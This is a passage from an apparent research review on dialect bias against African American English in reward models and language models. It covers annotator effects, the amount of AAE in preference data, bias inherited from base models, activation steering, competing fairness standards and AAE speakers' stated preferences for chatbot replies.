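Mire and colleagues call for a dataset in which AAE speakers write both versions of prompts and responses in the usual preference format. That would remove most errors introduced by rule-based conversion, but not the advantage an original response has over its rewrite. To remove that advantage, half the pairs could start from an AAE response and half from an SAE one. If reward models favored responses only because they were originals, they would prefer AAE in the first half and SAE in the second, by about the same amount.

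The double rewrite that Reber and colleagues developed for length is another solution. One translator would put an SAE response into AAE, a second would translate the result back into SAE, and the test would compare the two translations. The result could still be biased, because translators may tone down slang or profanity more often when translating into SAE.

The test would also need a misspelled SAE version of each response, with as many altered words as the AAE version. If a reward model gave the misspelled SAE and AAE versions the same low score, it would be reacting to spelling. If it scored the AAE version lower, the dialect itself would be the more likely cause. It would also help to test AAE grammar and AAE respellings separately, because a writer can use AAE grammar with standard spelling, as in "she working".

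After responses are reworded, the original labels may no longer hold, so AAE speakers should judge again which response is better. They could also say which version they would prefer to receive. Without this stated preference, a test can show that a reward model scores SAE higher but not whether that conflicts with what users prefer.

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports that language models show more dialect bias when they judge two texts together than when they rate each separately. Even in separate ratings, SAE tweets more often received the top scores for positive traits. Conventional reward models score one response at a time, so separate scoring is the right way to test them. But a language model that labels preference pairs usually receives both responses at once, so testing it with separate ratings could underestimate the dialect bias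 in its labels.

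## Where the dialect disparity comes from

A reward model could prefer SAE for several reasons. The people who label preference pairs may dislike AAE, or the pairs may contain too little of it. The language model used to build the reward model may already handle AAE badly. When a language model labels the pairs, its preferences may enter the data. Researchers have some evidence on each cause, but most of it comes from other tasks, such as judging whether tweets are offensive.

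### Human annotators

Developers publish little about who labels their preference data. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' alignment practices, describes the workers who labelled HH-RLHF for Anthropic in 2022. All were based in the US, 68% were White, and more than 70% had an undergraduate or master's degree. For Claude 3 and Claude 4, Anthropic described the workers' tasks and mentioned the outside platforms that manage them, but said little about the workers themselves. Among the labellers for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, 52.6% identified as Southeast Asian and 31.6% as White, according to *Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?* (2024), but neither these figures nor those for HH-RLHF cover dialect.

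The best evidence that annotators judge AAE harshly comes from datasets of offensive language. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) used a dialect classifier to estimate how likely each tweet in two crowdworker-labelled collections was to be in AAE. The estimate correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive" in one collection and at 0.35 with "abusive" in the other. A model trained on the first collection learned the association and wrongly marked 46% of inoffensive AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 9% of inoffensive tweets in white-aligned English.

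These correlations don't prove that the annotators were biased. The first collection began with a search for terms from a hate speech database, so its AAE tweets may have been more offensive than usual. Sap and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which separate groups of workers rated the same 1,351 tweets. Workers given no information about dialect judged that an AAE tweet could offend someone 42.5% of the time. The figure fell to 33.1% among workers told the tweet's likely dialect, and to 30.1% among those asked to consider the author's likely race. Telling workers the dialect had no significant effect on whether they themselves found the tweets offensive.

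Since the tweets were the same, the information must have changed how workers judged them. But the researchers note that workers may also have answered more cautiously to avoid seeming prejudiced. About 75% of the workers were White.

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) studied which annotators rate AAE as offensive. In their first study, 641 people rated 15 posts, including five in AAE without swearing or anti-Black content. None of the attitudes they measured, such as racist beliefs or a belief in "correct" English, was significantly associated with how offensive people found the AAE posts. Black and white annotators' ratings did not differ significantly (d = 0.14). But only about 83 participants were Black, so the margin of error was about ±0.23 and the study could have missed a modest difference.

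In the second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, 270 of them in AAE. Conservative annotators and those with more traditional values rated the AAE posts as slightly more offensive. But these posts could contain swearing, and in the first study the same kinds of annotator were also harsher on swearing in posts without AAE, so part of the effect may be a reaction to profanity. Neither study gives much reason to expect that hiring more Black annotators would by itself change the labels, although not all Black annotators speak AAE.

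No one has shown the same bias in preference labels. Mire and colleagues suggest that annotators who find AAE obscene could bring that reaction to preference judgements, but didn't test this. Choosing the more helpful of two answers is also a different task from rating a tweet, and annotators seem to rarely see AAE responses they could reject. Annotators may instead mark down swearing, misspellings or a casual tone in responses that aren't in AAE, and the reward model may then extend that penalty to AAE.

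### How much AAE the preference data contains

Mire and colleagues argue that a shortage of AAE in preference data could partly explain why reward models are less accurate on it. Public training data was available for 13 of their 17 reward models. They sampled up to 30,000 examples from each dataset and ran the dialect classifier that Sap and colleagues had used on tweets on them. The average AAE probability for each model's data was between 5% and 8%. The better responses in RewardBench average 6% before rewording, so the training data resembles AAE about as much as ordinary chatbot answers do.

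The classifier isn't well suited to measuring small amounts of AAE. Blodgett, Green and O'Connor built it in 2016 from tweets with known locations and census data on the neighbourhoods they came from. It relies on vocabulary, so an answer that uses AAE grammar with standard spelling may hardly register. Its estimates for the RewardBench responses rose only slightly after rewording.

If SAE answers score 5% on average and AAE answers score 39%, as the human-written AAE texts do, a dataset with an average of 8% would be about 9% AAE. If SAE answers average 8% instead, the dataset would contain no AAE. These figures make a large share of natural AAE unlikely, but the dataset could contain a few percent or none.

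If scarcity of AAE caused the accuracy loss, reward models whose data contained more AAE should lose less accuracy. In the published figures for the 13 models, AAE probability does correlate negatively with the size of the loss, but the correlation is weak, at about −0.3. With so few models and such a narrow range of probabilities, it could easily be due to chance.

The scarcity of AAE also doesn't explain why the preference favours SAE. In a dataset with no AAE, both responses in every pair would be in SAE, and such pairs can't determine a bonus for SAE, just as pairs of equally long responses can't determine a length bonus.

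If the bonus were then as likely to be negative as positive, some of the 17 reward models should have preferred the reworded AAE replies, but none did. Something must have pushed them all in the same direction, such as a preference inherited from the base model or a learned penalty for misspelled text. The results on human-written pairs are closer to what we would expect from scarcity alone, since the models' preferences went in both directions.

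### What the base model contributes

A base model's preferences can survive the training that turns it into a reward model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues showed this for values in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026). They had ten open reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma, score single words as answers to 54 prompts. Half the prompts asked for something like the greatest thing ever, and half asked for the worst.

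On the positive prompts, the Llama reward models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than the Gemma reward models did, while the Gemma models ranked words about relationships, such as "love", higher. The negative prompts reversed the pattern, and the effect size was 0.40 to 0.43. The base models, before instruction tuning, already differed in the same way in the probabilities they gave these words.

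The ten reward models also differed in their preference data and training methods, so Christian and colleagues trained their own from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using identical data and settings. On about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two narrowed early in training, then levelled off about a third of the way through without closing. In further runs on 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another source, more data reduced the gap, and mitigating it took about 100,000 pairs.

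Reward models built on a third base model, Qwen, still differed from those built on the other two after training on 100,000 preference pairs. Two reward models from other researchers showed a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs, though their training method was designed to preserve some of the base model's behaviour.

Christian and colleagues didn't test dialect. Their method compares base models with each other, so it would miss a bias that all of them share, and difficulty with AAE may be such a bias.

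Yang measured this difficulty in nine base models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, using the same paired problems as in the reward-model test. Every model had a higher prediction loss on the AAE versions, by an average of 0.56 nats per token. This means the models gave a typical AAE token a probability about 43% lower than a typical SAE token (e^(−0.56) ≈ 0.57).

Yang also compared gradients, which give the direction in which training on a text would change a model's weights. Yang measured their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The gradients for the SAE and AAE versions of the same problem had an average similarity of 0.35, compared with 0.57 for two unrelated SAE problems. What a model learns from SAE text may therefore carry over less well to AAE than to other SAE text.

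However, unusual spelling alone can have a similar effect. When Yang deleted 15% of the characters in the SAE problems, their similarity to the originals was 0.36, and with random capital letters it was 0.34. Unrelated problems from the same benchmark may also share stock instructions, which would raise the 0.57 used for comparison.

One possible cause is the tokenizer, which often splits AAE spellings into more pieces than their SAE equivalents. Yang tested this by feeding text to nine instruction-tuned models one character at a time. The accuracy gap between SAE and AAE widened in five models and narrowed in four. The models were also more uncertain about what would come next in the AAE text in 93% of pairs, the same share as with the normal tokenizer. Yang's introduction describes this gap in uncertainty as narrower, but the detailed results show no consistent change. The experiment doesn't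 rule out the tokenizer as an original cause, because the models had already been trained on text split in the usual way.

The models lost about 3 points of accuracy on the AAE problems, more than they lost on SAE text that Yang had corrupted or translated into other languages. Yet their internal representations of the AAE problems were closer to those of the SAE originals than their representations of the corrupted or translated versions were. A reward model built on such a base could therefore represent an AAE answer much like its SAE counterpart and still judge its correctness less accurately.

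Grammar may matter as well as spelling. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* identifies syntactic features as the strongest trigger of a preference for SAE in six language models. However, another language model, Gemini-3-flash, wrote the SAE versions, and language models may find model-written text easier to predict than people's tweets.

None of these experiments shows that reward models give low scores to text that their base models predict poorly. The human-written pairs suggest that predictability and reward are only weakly linked. Most of those pairs come from Groenwold and colleagues' tweets, and Yang found that the AAE version was harder to predict in 92% of a sample of them. Yet nine of Mire and colleagues' reward models preferred AAE on the human-written pairs. Yang trained no models and acknowledges that the experiments therefore can't identify where in training the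 disparity arises.

### Language models as labellers

When a language model labels preference pairs, the way it responds to a dialect can affect the labels. The closest evidence on quality judgements concerns languages rather than dialects. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), Zhou, Luo and colleagues had seven language models choose between a correct and an incorrect answer to exam questions in 15 languages. The models were most accurate in European languages and least accurate in Swahili and Yoruba, even when both answers were in the same language.

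In other comparisons, one answer was in English and the other was not. The prompt told the judges to ignore language, but when the question was in English, most still favoured the English answer, whether or not it was correct. When the question was in another language, the judges' preferences varied. Aya-Expanse-32B almost always leaned towards English, while M-Prometheus-14B almost always leaned towards the language of the question, which resembles dialect mirroring.

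Zhou and colleagues also asked whether judges simply prefer text with low perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model. For M-Prometheus-14B, the difference in perplexity between two answers correlated with its preference at only −0.3 to −0.4, which accounts for 9% to 16% of the variation. Language still helped predict the judge's choice after they controlled for perplexity, especially for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba.

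Yang's loss gap of 0.56 nats means that perplexity is about 1.75 times as high for AAE as for SAE. If judges react to AAE as they do to other languages, this difference would push them towards SAE, and some bias could remain after accounting for perplexity. But AAE is much closer to SAE than Yoruba is, so the size of the effect is hard to guess. The evidence on pairwise comparison for AAE, as in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, comes from judgements of people's traits rather than choices between helpful answers.

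### Separating the causes

Some of the reward models in Mire and colleagues' published results share a base model or training data, which allows a rough comparison of the effects of each. In the table, each letter stands for a collection of preference pairs, and a positive d means the reward model preferred SAE.

| Reward model | Base model | Preference data | d, replies to AAE prompts | d, human-written pairs |
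|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Mistral-7B | Mistral 7B | A | 0.75 | 0.08 |
| Gemma-2B baseline | Gemma 2B | A | 0.34 | −0.17 |
| FsfairX | Llama 3 8B | B | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| OffsetBias | Llama 3 8B | B plus pairs meant to reduce bias | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| GRM-Llama3-8B | Llama 3 8B | C | 0.72 | −0.26 |
| Tulu-2-8B | Llama 3 8B | D | 0.72 | −0.03 |

On replies to AAE prompts, the two reward models trained on the same data but built on different base models, Gemma 2B and Mistral 7B, differ by 0.41, while the four built on Llama 3 8B differ by at most 0.14. This suggests that the base model has a large effect. On human-written pairs, however, the four Llama models differ by as much as 0.51, so data or training method seems to matter more there. The comparison is rough because Mistral 7B is about three times the size of Gemma 2B, and the developers didn't all use the same training procedure.

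A proper experiment would train reward models that differ in only one respect, then compare how they score SAE and AAE replies to the same prompts. Researchers could test the effect of annotators by having AAE speakers and a developer's usual workers label the same pairs, some of which contain AAE. They could have a language model label those pairs to test the effect of AI labellers. They could test coverage by replacing some pairs with AAE pairs, and the base model by repeating Christian and colleagues' design with dialect in place of values.

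Some of these causes lead to different predictions. If the only problem is a scarcity of AAE pairs, adding more with a developer's usual labels should reduce the disparity. If the usual annotators penalise AAE, adding those pairs could strengthen the preference for SAE, because more of the labels would reflect that preference. A preference inherited from the base model should be strongest early in training and weaken as the reward model is trained on more relevant pairs, as the gap between Llama and Gemma did.

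No one appears to have run any of these experiments for dialect. MultiPref would be an easy starting point for studying the effect of labellers, since experts, non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo all labelled the same pairs. But its responses probably contain very little AAE, so comparing reward models trained on the different labels would mainly reveal indirect effects, such as a penalty for informal writing that carries over to AAE.

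## What the disparity does to the responses dialect speakers receive

A reward model's dialect bias could affect AAE speakers in two ways. If the reward model is worse at telling good answers from bad ones when the prompt is in AAE, the policy learns less from those prompts. If it scores SAE replies above equally good AAE replies, training pushes the policy towards SAE whichever dialect the user writes in. Most studies of how chatbots treat AAE speakers test finished models, which makes it hard to separate either effect from what the model learned in earlier training.

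The average reward-model accuracies that Mire and colleagues report, 78% in SAE and 74% in AAE, give a rough size for the first effect. Suppose a policy samples one good and one bad answer to each prompt, and the two rewards always differ by the same amount. In SAE, training favours the good answer in 78% of cases and the bad one in 22%, a net advantage of 56 points. In AAE the advantage is 48 points, so the push towards good answers is 14% weaker. The real difference may be smaller, because Mire and colleagues reworded the responses as well as the prompts, while policies usually answer AAE prompts in SAE. The difference also doesn't arise for problems with checkable answers, where a program marks the answer without reading the prompt.

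A reward bonus for SAE replies affects the optimal policy exponentially, as a length bonus does. With a bonus of 0.2 and β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of an SAE reply by e², or about 7.4, although a bonus of that size corresponds to people choosing the SAE reply only 55% of the time. If the starting model answers AAE prompts in AAE 20% of the time, the optimal policy does so 3% of the time. If the starting model never replies in AAE, the bonus changes nothing because every reply gets it.

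### Which dialect the models write

A few years ago, chatbots replied to AAE almost entirely in SAE. Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, gave GPT-3.5 Turbo about 50 informal messages in each of ten varieties of English. Two reviewers counted ten distinctive features of each variety in the messages and in the replies. The AAE messages contained 63 such features and the replies contained 2, or 3%. For SAE the counts were 295 and 230, or 78%. A model that answered everyone in SAE would score just as well on the SAE messages, so the 78% isn't evidence that the model was mirroring its users.

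Among the eight varieties other than SAE and Standard British English, the share of features kept ranged from 2% for Jamaican English to 16% for Indian English, and it rose with the estimated number of speakers. Fleisig and colleagues suggest that this is because more training text exists in varieties with more speakers. That points towards pretraining, because a reward bonus for SAE would lower all eight figures but wouldn't obviously rank them by number of speakers.

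Native speakers then rated replies to messages in their own variety on five-point scales. On average, speakers of the eight varieties rated the replies 25% more demeaning, 19% more stereotyping and 15% more condescending than SAE and British speakers rated theirs, and 9% worse at understanding the message. AAE speakers, however, didn't find the replies more stereotyping, and their ratings for demeaning content were among the lowest of the eight, though they did find the replies less natural. Each group rated only replies to its own variety, so some of these differences may come from how different groups use a rating scale. The messages also came from different sources, with Reddit posts for SAE and tweets for AAE.

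Asking a model to imitate the user's dialect didn't help much. When Fleisig and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to match the style of the message, ratings for stereotyping rose by 9% across all varieties and those for comprehension fell by 6%. GPT-4's imitations showed better comprehension than GPT-3.5's, but raters found them 18% more stereotyping. Removing a reward model's preference for SAE therefore wouldn't be enough to produce good replies in AAE, even for users who want them.

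*LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, published in July 2026, covers newer models and naturally written AAE. The researchers had a language model translate 17,479 AAE tweets into SAE, then split both versions of each tweet into a beginning and a continuation. They measured how probable each continuation was under six instruction-tuned models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room". Across all the tweets, all six models assigned lower perplexity to the SAE continuations, even after an AAE beginning.

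The multiple-choice version of the test, in which Gemma-3 and DeepSeek-R1 were the exceptions, is less stable. With the researchers' usual way of splitting the tweets, Phi-4 chose the AAE continuation after an AAE beginning 40.1% of the time. With another way of splitting them, it did so 60.1% of the time. The researchers blame missing or repeated words where mismatched halves join. Gemma-3's figure also fell from 63.4% to 42.9% on a different sample of tweets. The researchers therefore rely mainly on a score built from log-probabilities:

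LP = b(SAE) − b(AAE).

Here b(SAE) is how much higher the log-probability of the SAE continuation is than that of the AAE continuation after an SAE beginning, and b(AAE) is how much higher the AAE continuation's is after an AAE beginning. LP was positive for all six models regardless of how the researchers split the tweets.

But a model can have a positive LP and still respond to the user's dialect. Suppose that after an SAE beginning, the SAE continuation has a log-probability of −20 and the AAE continuation −60, so b(SAE) is 40. After an AAE beginning, the values are −30 and −45, so b(AAE) is −15. LP is 55, which mostly reflects how much easier the SAE text is to predict. But the AAE beginning cut the SAE continuation's lead from 40 to 15, so the model did respond to dialect. The sum b(SAE) + b(AAE), here 25, measures that response and would be zero if the beginning's dialect made no difference.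 Gemma-3, for example, had the highest LP of the six models, about 89, although in the original multiple-choice test it matched AAE beginnings most often.

The researchers also compared LP across four groups of AAE features: nonstandard auxiliaries such as "finna", aspect markers such as habitual "be", words placed before the verb such as "done" in "she done finished", and sentence-level constructions such as negative concord. All four groups had a positive LP in every model, and the sentence-level group, especially negative concord, always had the highest. However, the groups contain different tweets, and LP adds up over all the words in a continuation. Longer tweets, or tweets with more AAE features of every kind, would score higher whether or not they used negative concord. Changing only the negative concord in each tweet would be a better test of its effect.

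### Steering a model towards AAE

The same study tested a correction that needs no retraining. It resembles Fein and colleagues' correction of a reward model's activations for verbosity, but it adds a direction instead of removing one. For each layer, the researchers averaged the difference in activations between the beginnings of AAE tweets and their SAE counterparts over 7,000 pairs. They then scaled the average to length 1 to get a direction, v, that points from SAE towards AAE.

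To decide which layers to change, they added noise to the words that carried AAE features and then restored the original activations at one layer at a time. They kept the four layers where restoring them did most to move the model towards the AAE continuation. While the model generates text, the method replaces the activations h at each of those layers with

h + s · w · v,

where w is the layer's share of the total restoring effect and s sets the overall strength.

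On 2,000 other pairs, steering made models choose the AAE continuation of an AAE beginning more often, by 18 to 24 percentage points. For Phi-4, the share rose from 39.3% to 58.3%. LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, raised the share by 6 to 12 points. Steering changed choices after SAE beginnings by at most 3 points, and scores on general knowledge and mathematics tests by at most 2.5. Its main drawback was that Phi-3's perplexity on SAE text rose by 19%.

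Three native AAE speakers on the research team then compared steered and unsteered continuations of 200 posts without knowing which was which. They judged the steered version a better match for the writer's dialect in 73.0% of cases and the unsteered one in 9.8%. They flagged the AAE as exaggerated in 5.1% of steered continuations, compared with 35.2% of unsteered ones. This is a better result than Fleisig and colleagues got by asking models to imitate the writer's dialect. But these models were continuing a person's own post, so the result applies more directly to writing tools than to conversation. A writing assistant that changes someone's dialect alters that person's words, which a chatbot replying in SAE does not do.

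### Whether the answers are worse

Recent models still answer AAE prompts less accurately. Yang found lower accuracy on AAE versions of reasoning problems in every model family tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Models can also interpret a text differently when only its dialect changes. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* had the six models label the sentiment of tweets. Among tweets that a model labeled the same in the original and in a second AAE version, switching to SAE changed the label for 13% with Gemma-3 and 48% with Llama-3.1-70B.

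Both results could occur without a biased reward model. Yang's base models predicted AAE text less well before any preference training, and the reasoning problems have definite answers that a developer could check with a program.

Comparing models at successive stages of training is more informative. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) does this for US, Indian and Nigerian English, using transcripts of a game in which one player gives hints and the other guesses a secret word. The models received each transcript up to just before the correct guess and had to name the word.

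The base model Mistral 7B got about 8% right in all three varieties of English. Supervised fine-tuning on example answers raised accuracy by 29.3 points for US English, 20.3 for Nigerian English and 15.2 for Indian English. A second fine-tuned version of Mistral showed a similar pattern, with gains of 36.3, 27.9 and 20.3 points, respectively. The preference training that followed changed accuracy much less. DPO, which produced Zephyr, significantly improved accuracy only for US English. PPO against a reward model, which produced Starling, made no significant difference, although accuracy fell most for Nigerian English.

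Most of the gap therefore appeared before any reward model was involved. Fine-tuning may only have exposed a gap left by pretraining, since a base model that gets 8% right probably doesn't follow the instructions well enough to show a difference in comprehension. The tests used transcripts of speech and didn't include AAE, so the size of the gap may be different for typed AAE.

### Stereotypes before and after preference training

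For AAE itself, the comparisons of models before and after preference training measure stereotypes. They use matched-guise probing, a method that Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted from sociolinguistics in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. In the original method, researchers play listeners the same message in two dialects and ask what the speaker is like. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues put an AAE or SAE tweet into a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be" and compared the probabilities of next words such as "intelligent" and "lazy". They call the resulting associations covert because the prompt never mentions race. To measure overt stereotypes, they named the racial group instead.

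GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, three older models trained without human feedback, associated AAE most strongly with words such as "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". Pretraining alone can therefore produce covert stereotypes. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant, the models tested convicted 68.7% of AAE speakers and 62.1% of SAE speakers. Hofmann and colleagues also tested text with added noise and other dialects such as Appalachian English, and found that a general bias against nonstandard writing couldn't adequately explain the stereotypes.

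To study the effect of human feedback, the researchers compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average favourability of overt stereotypes about African Americans rose from 0.22 to 1.05. The average for covert stereotypes about speakers of African American English changed little, from −1.15 to −1.03. The comparison used nine prompts per model, and the reported spread implies a margin of error of about 0.4, so a moderate change in either direction could have been missed. OpenAI had also changed other parts of the training between the two models.

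Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, avoided that last problem by doing the preference training themselves. They started from Llama 3 8B and trained it on HH-RLHF with three methods: DPO; ORPO, which also needs no reward model; and RLOO, which samples several replies to a prompt and scores them with one. They then calculated an association score for each trait or job t. For tweets paired by meaning, the score is

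q(t) = average of log[P(t | AAE tweet) / P(t | SAE tweet)].

A score of 0.35 means that the trait is typically about 1.4 times as probable after the AAE tweet. The scores in the table are averages over tweets paired by meaning and unrelated AAE and SAE tweets. Each difference is the score for unfavourable traits or low-prestige jobs minus the score for favourable traits or high-prestige jobs, so a larger difference means a more negative view of AAE speakers.

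| Model | Unfavourable traits | Favourable traits | Difference | Low-prestige jobs | High-prestige jobs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.353 | 0.230 | 0.123 | 0.048 | −0.055 | 0.103 |
| After DPO | 0.551 | 0.238 | 0.313 | 0.088 | −0.344 | 0.432 |
| After ORPO | 0.606 | 0.371 | 0.235 | 0.194 | 0.076 | 0.118 |
| After RLOO | 0.426 | 0.281 | 0.145 | 0.141 | 0.031 | 0.110 |

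Barnhart and colleagues conclude that preference training changes covert bias only marginally, though it can sometimes amplify it. Dialect may not be the cause of the apparent amplification under DPO. On tweets paired by meaning, DPO raised the trait scores by 0.175 on average with a standard deviation of only 0.031, so favourable and unfavourable traits rose almost equally. Job scores on the same tweets fell by 0.022 on average, compared with 0.239 on the unrelated tweets. Most of the increase in the differences therefore came from the unrelated tweets, which vary in subject as well as dialect.

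RLOO is the closest of the three to ordinary RLHF, and it changed the differences least. The paper's main text names OffsetBias, which preferred SAE replies in Mire and colleagues' audit, as the reward model, but an appendix names ArmoRM. Whichever was used, the policy barely learned from it. After RLOO, the average reward on 1,000 replies rose only from 0.062 to 0.064 under ArmoRM and fell from −6.84 to −7.10 under OffsetBias. The RLOO result therefore doesn't show how a bias in the reward would affect a policy that had learned to earn more reward.

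Barnhart and colleagues also trained the model on 74,806 HH-RLHF examples that GPT-3.5 Turbo had translated into AAE. This made the model associate traits and jobs in general more with AAE, but it didn't remove the underlying pattern. Both responses in each translated pair were in AAE, so the model had no comparison between dialects to learn from.

All of these tests measure what a model predicts about a speaker. A model that associates AAE with low-prestige jobs might give an AAE speaker less ambitious career advice, but neither study examined replies to users.

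### When a reward model's bias reaches the policy

In one case, Ryan and colleagues found that a strong bias in a reward model didn't carry over to the policy trained with it. They gave Starling's reward model 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, with each of 181 countries as the answer. The reward model's ranking of countries correlated at 0.93 with Americans' opinions in a 2017 Gallup poll. The policy's ranking correlated poorly with the reward model's and was much like its base model's. They infer that a reward model doesn't shape preferences on subjects that never come up during training.

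Unlike opinions about countries, dialect is present in every reply, so a bonus for SAE could apply to any prompt. But if current policies write as little AAE as GPT-3.5 did, there is little AAE for the bonus to remove, although it might still penalise casual wording that resembles AAE.

The bonus would matter more to a developer who tried to introduce dialect mirroring. Suppose fine-tuning taught a model to answer half of all AAE prompts in AAE. Further training with a bonus of 0.2 for SAE and β = 0.1 would lower the optimal share to 12%. The developer might conclude that mirroring is hard to teach, even though the reward model caused the drop.

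### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have trained the same starting policy separately against two reward models that differ only in dialect bias. A developer could train both reward models from the same base model on the same preference pairs, then add pairs of replies with the same meaning, one in AAE and one in SAE. The SAE reply would be marked as preferred in half of the added pairs for one model and in 55% for the other, which corresponds to a reward bonus of 0.2 for SAE. Before using the reward models, the developer would have to check on new pairs that their dialect bias differs by about that much and that they are otherwise equally accurate.

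Researchers would then train the same starting model against each reward model, using several random seeds and prompts in both dialects. The starting model would need to write in AAE some of the time already, because otherwise neither reward model could change how often it does. AAE speakers could rate the replies while the researchers measured correctness and counted AAE features.

To test the effect of lower accuracy, the developer would need to train a second pair of reward models. For one of them, the developer would reverse some labels at random on AAE prompts only, leaving the preference between dialects unchanged. The policies trained with the two models would have the same pretraining, so if the one trained on the noisier rewards gave worse answers to AAE prompts, the lower accuracy would be the cause.

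## Standards of fairness for dialect and attempts to meet them

Removing dialect bias from a reward model first requires deciding how an unbiased model would behave. One standard, equal scores, requires that a reply earn the same reward in AAE as in SAE if its content is the same. Another, equal accuracy, requires that the model pick the better of two replies as often in AAE as in SAE. A more demanding standard, agreement with speakers, requires that the model's scores predict what AAE speakers prefer, including which dialect they want a reply in.

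A reward model can meet one of these standards and fail another. The table gives invented scores from three reward models for a good and a poor reply to the same AAE prompt.

| Reward model | Good reply, SAE | Poor reply, SAE | Good reply, AAE | Poor reply, AAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Model A ranks the good reply first in both dialects, so it is equally accurate in both, but it scores every AAE reply one point lower. Model B's scores average 2 in each dialect, so it would pass a test like Yang's, which requires only an average gap of zero, but it ranks the poor AAE reply above the good one. Model C gives each reply the same score in both dialects, which also guarantees equal accuracy, provided the rewording hasn't changed which reply is better.

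Model C's rewards match AAE speakers' preferences only if those speakers are evenly split between wanting the good reply in AAE and wanting it in SAE. If 73% would rather get it in SAE, the reward gap that predicts their choices is 1, as in model A.

A useless reward model can meet the first two standards. A model that gave every text the same score would meet the standard of equal scores, and one that guessed at random would be equally accurate in both dialects. A developer could even equalize accuracy by making the model worse at SAE. Both standards therefore need to be combined with a minimum level of accuracy.

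Equal accuracy also does not specify whose judgements the model should predict. Mire and colleagues kept the benchmark's original labels when they reworded its items in AAE. In one item, a user asks for help interpreting blood test results, and the reply labelled as better recommends a healthcare professional. InternLM2-20B chose that reply in SAE, but in AAE it chose one that offered to look at the results. The test counts this as an error, although some users would want the offer. No one appears to have tested a reward model against the preferences of AAE speakers.

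### Whether to answer AAE in AAE

Some AAE speakers switch to SAE when they use a chatbot because they expect better results. Qualitative research by Cunningham, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), which Mire and colleagues discuss, found that having to do this left some of them frustrated and feeling like outsiders. A reward model that was equally accurate on AAE and SAE prompts would help, because training would then reward good answers equally reliably in both cases. But people who want a chatbot to understand AAE may not want it to write in AAE.

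In the experiments so far, AAE speakers have mostly preferred SAE from a chatbot. *Finding A Voice* (Finch, Paek and colleagues, 2025) took 100 written dialogues in which a chatbot plays a role such as doctor or teacher, and used three language models to reword the chatbot's turns in light, medium or heavy AAE. Twelve university students who had grown up around AAE and used it frequently rated the SAE and AAE versions. The SAE version scored highest on every quality, with especially large leads on trustworthiness and suitability for the role. Heavy AAE did worst. It averaged more than three respellings per turn, which Finch and colleagues suspect made it seem exaggerated and offensive.

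The results were different for speech. Eight raters heard the chatbot in an African American voice, cloned from a recorded interview, or in a standard American one. They rated the African American voice speaking SAE higher than the standard voice on comprehension, ease of communication, similarity to the listener and willingness to engage. When the African American voice used light AAE, they still rated it higher than the standard voice on warmth and similarity. So the raters didn't object to a chatbot that sounded African American, but the sample was small and all from one university, so the results may not hold for AAE speakers in general.

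Participants in a larger experiment also favoured SAE, but by less. For *Not Like Us, Hunty*, Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2025) recruited 498 Black Americans who used AAE. Participants watched short videos and answered hard questions about details, such as the colour of a watch, with suggestions from two simulated assistants. They could not see the actual answer in the suggestions, so the assistants differed only in phrasing. The roughly 400 participants who recognised the AAE as AAE accepted slightly more suggestions from the SAE assistant (d = 0.12) and trusted it slightly more (d = 0.19). The effect was larger when they had to say which assistant they preferred (d = 0.44). In a parallel experiment, 487 speakers of queer slang had no clear preference between an assistant that used their slang and one that used SAE, so the AAE result may not apply to other kinds of in-group language.

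Participants' comments varied more than the averages suggest. One said the AAE assistant "just sounds more fun to interact with", while another said it "sounds like a joke and not natural". A third disliked the idea of an AI using AAE, especially if the programmer wasn't Black. Basoah and colleagues suggest that people may see the assistant as claiming an identity it can't have. Mire and colleagues raise the same concern about appropriation, and add that better comprehension of AAE could make its speakers easier to monitor. *Should AI Mimic People?* (Basoah, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) describes the same tension in writing assistants, where the choice is between tools that leave out Black American language and tools that imitate it.

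Neither experiment tested dialect mirroring. Finch and colleagues reworded only the chatbot's turns, so the user in each dialogue still wrote in SAE. Basoah and colleagues asked their questions in SAE, which they acknowledge may have made the exchange less natural. The results are good evidence that many AAE speakers don't want an assistant to start using AAE unprompted, but weaker evidence about what people want when they write to it in AAE. In both experiments, language models wrote the AAE, and several of Finch and colleagues' raters thought it sounded like a young man, although the instructions had asked for a middle-aged woman. People might respond better to more natural AAE.

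A harder problem with relying on stated preferences is that stigma may shape them. One of Basoah and colleagues' participants said the SAE assistant sounded intelligent, whereas the AAE one didn't seem to know "proper English". If stigma does shape speakers' preferences, a reward model that matches them will learn some of it. But a developer who overrode those preferences would be telling AAE speakers which dialect they ought to want. Finch and colleagues think preferences might change as people get used to chatbots that use other varieties of English, but nobody has tested this.

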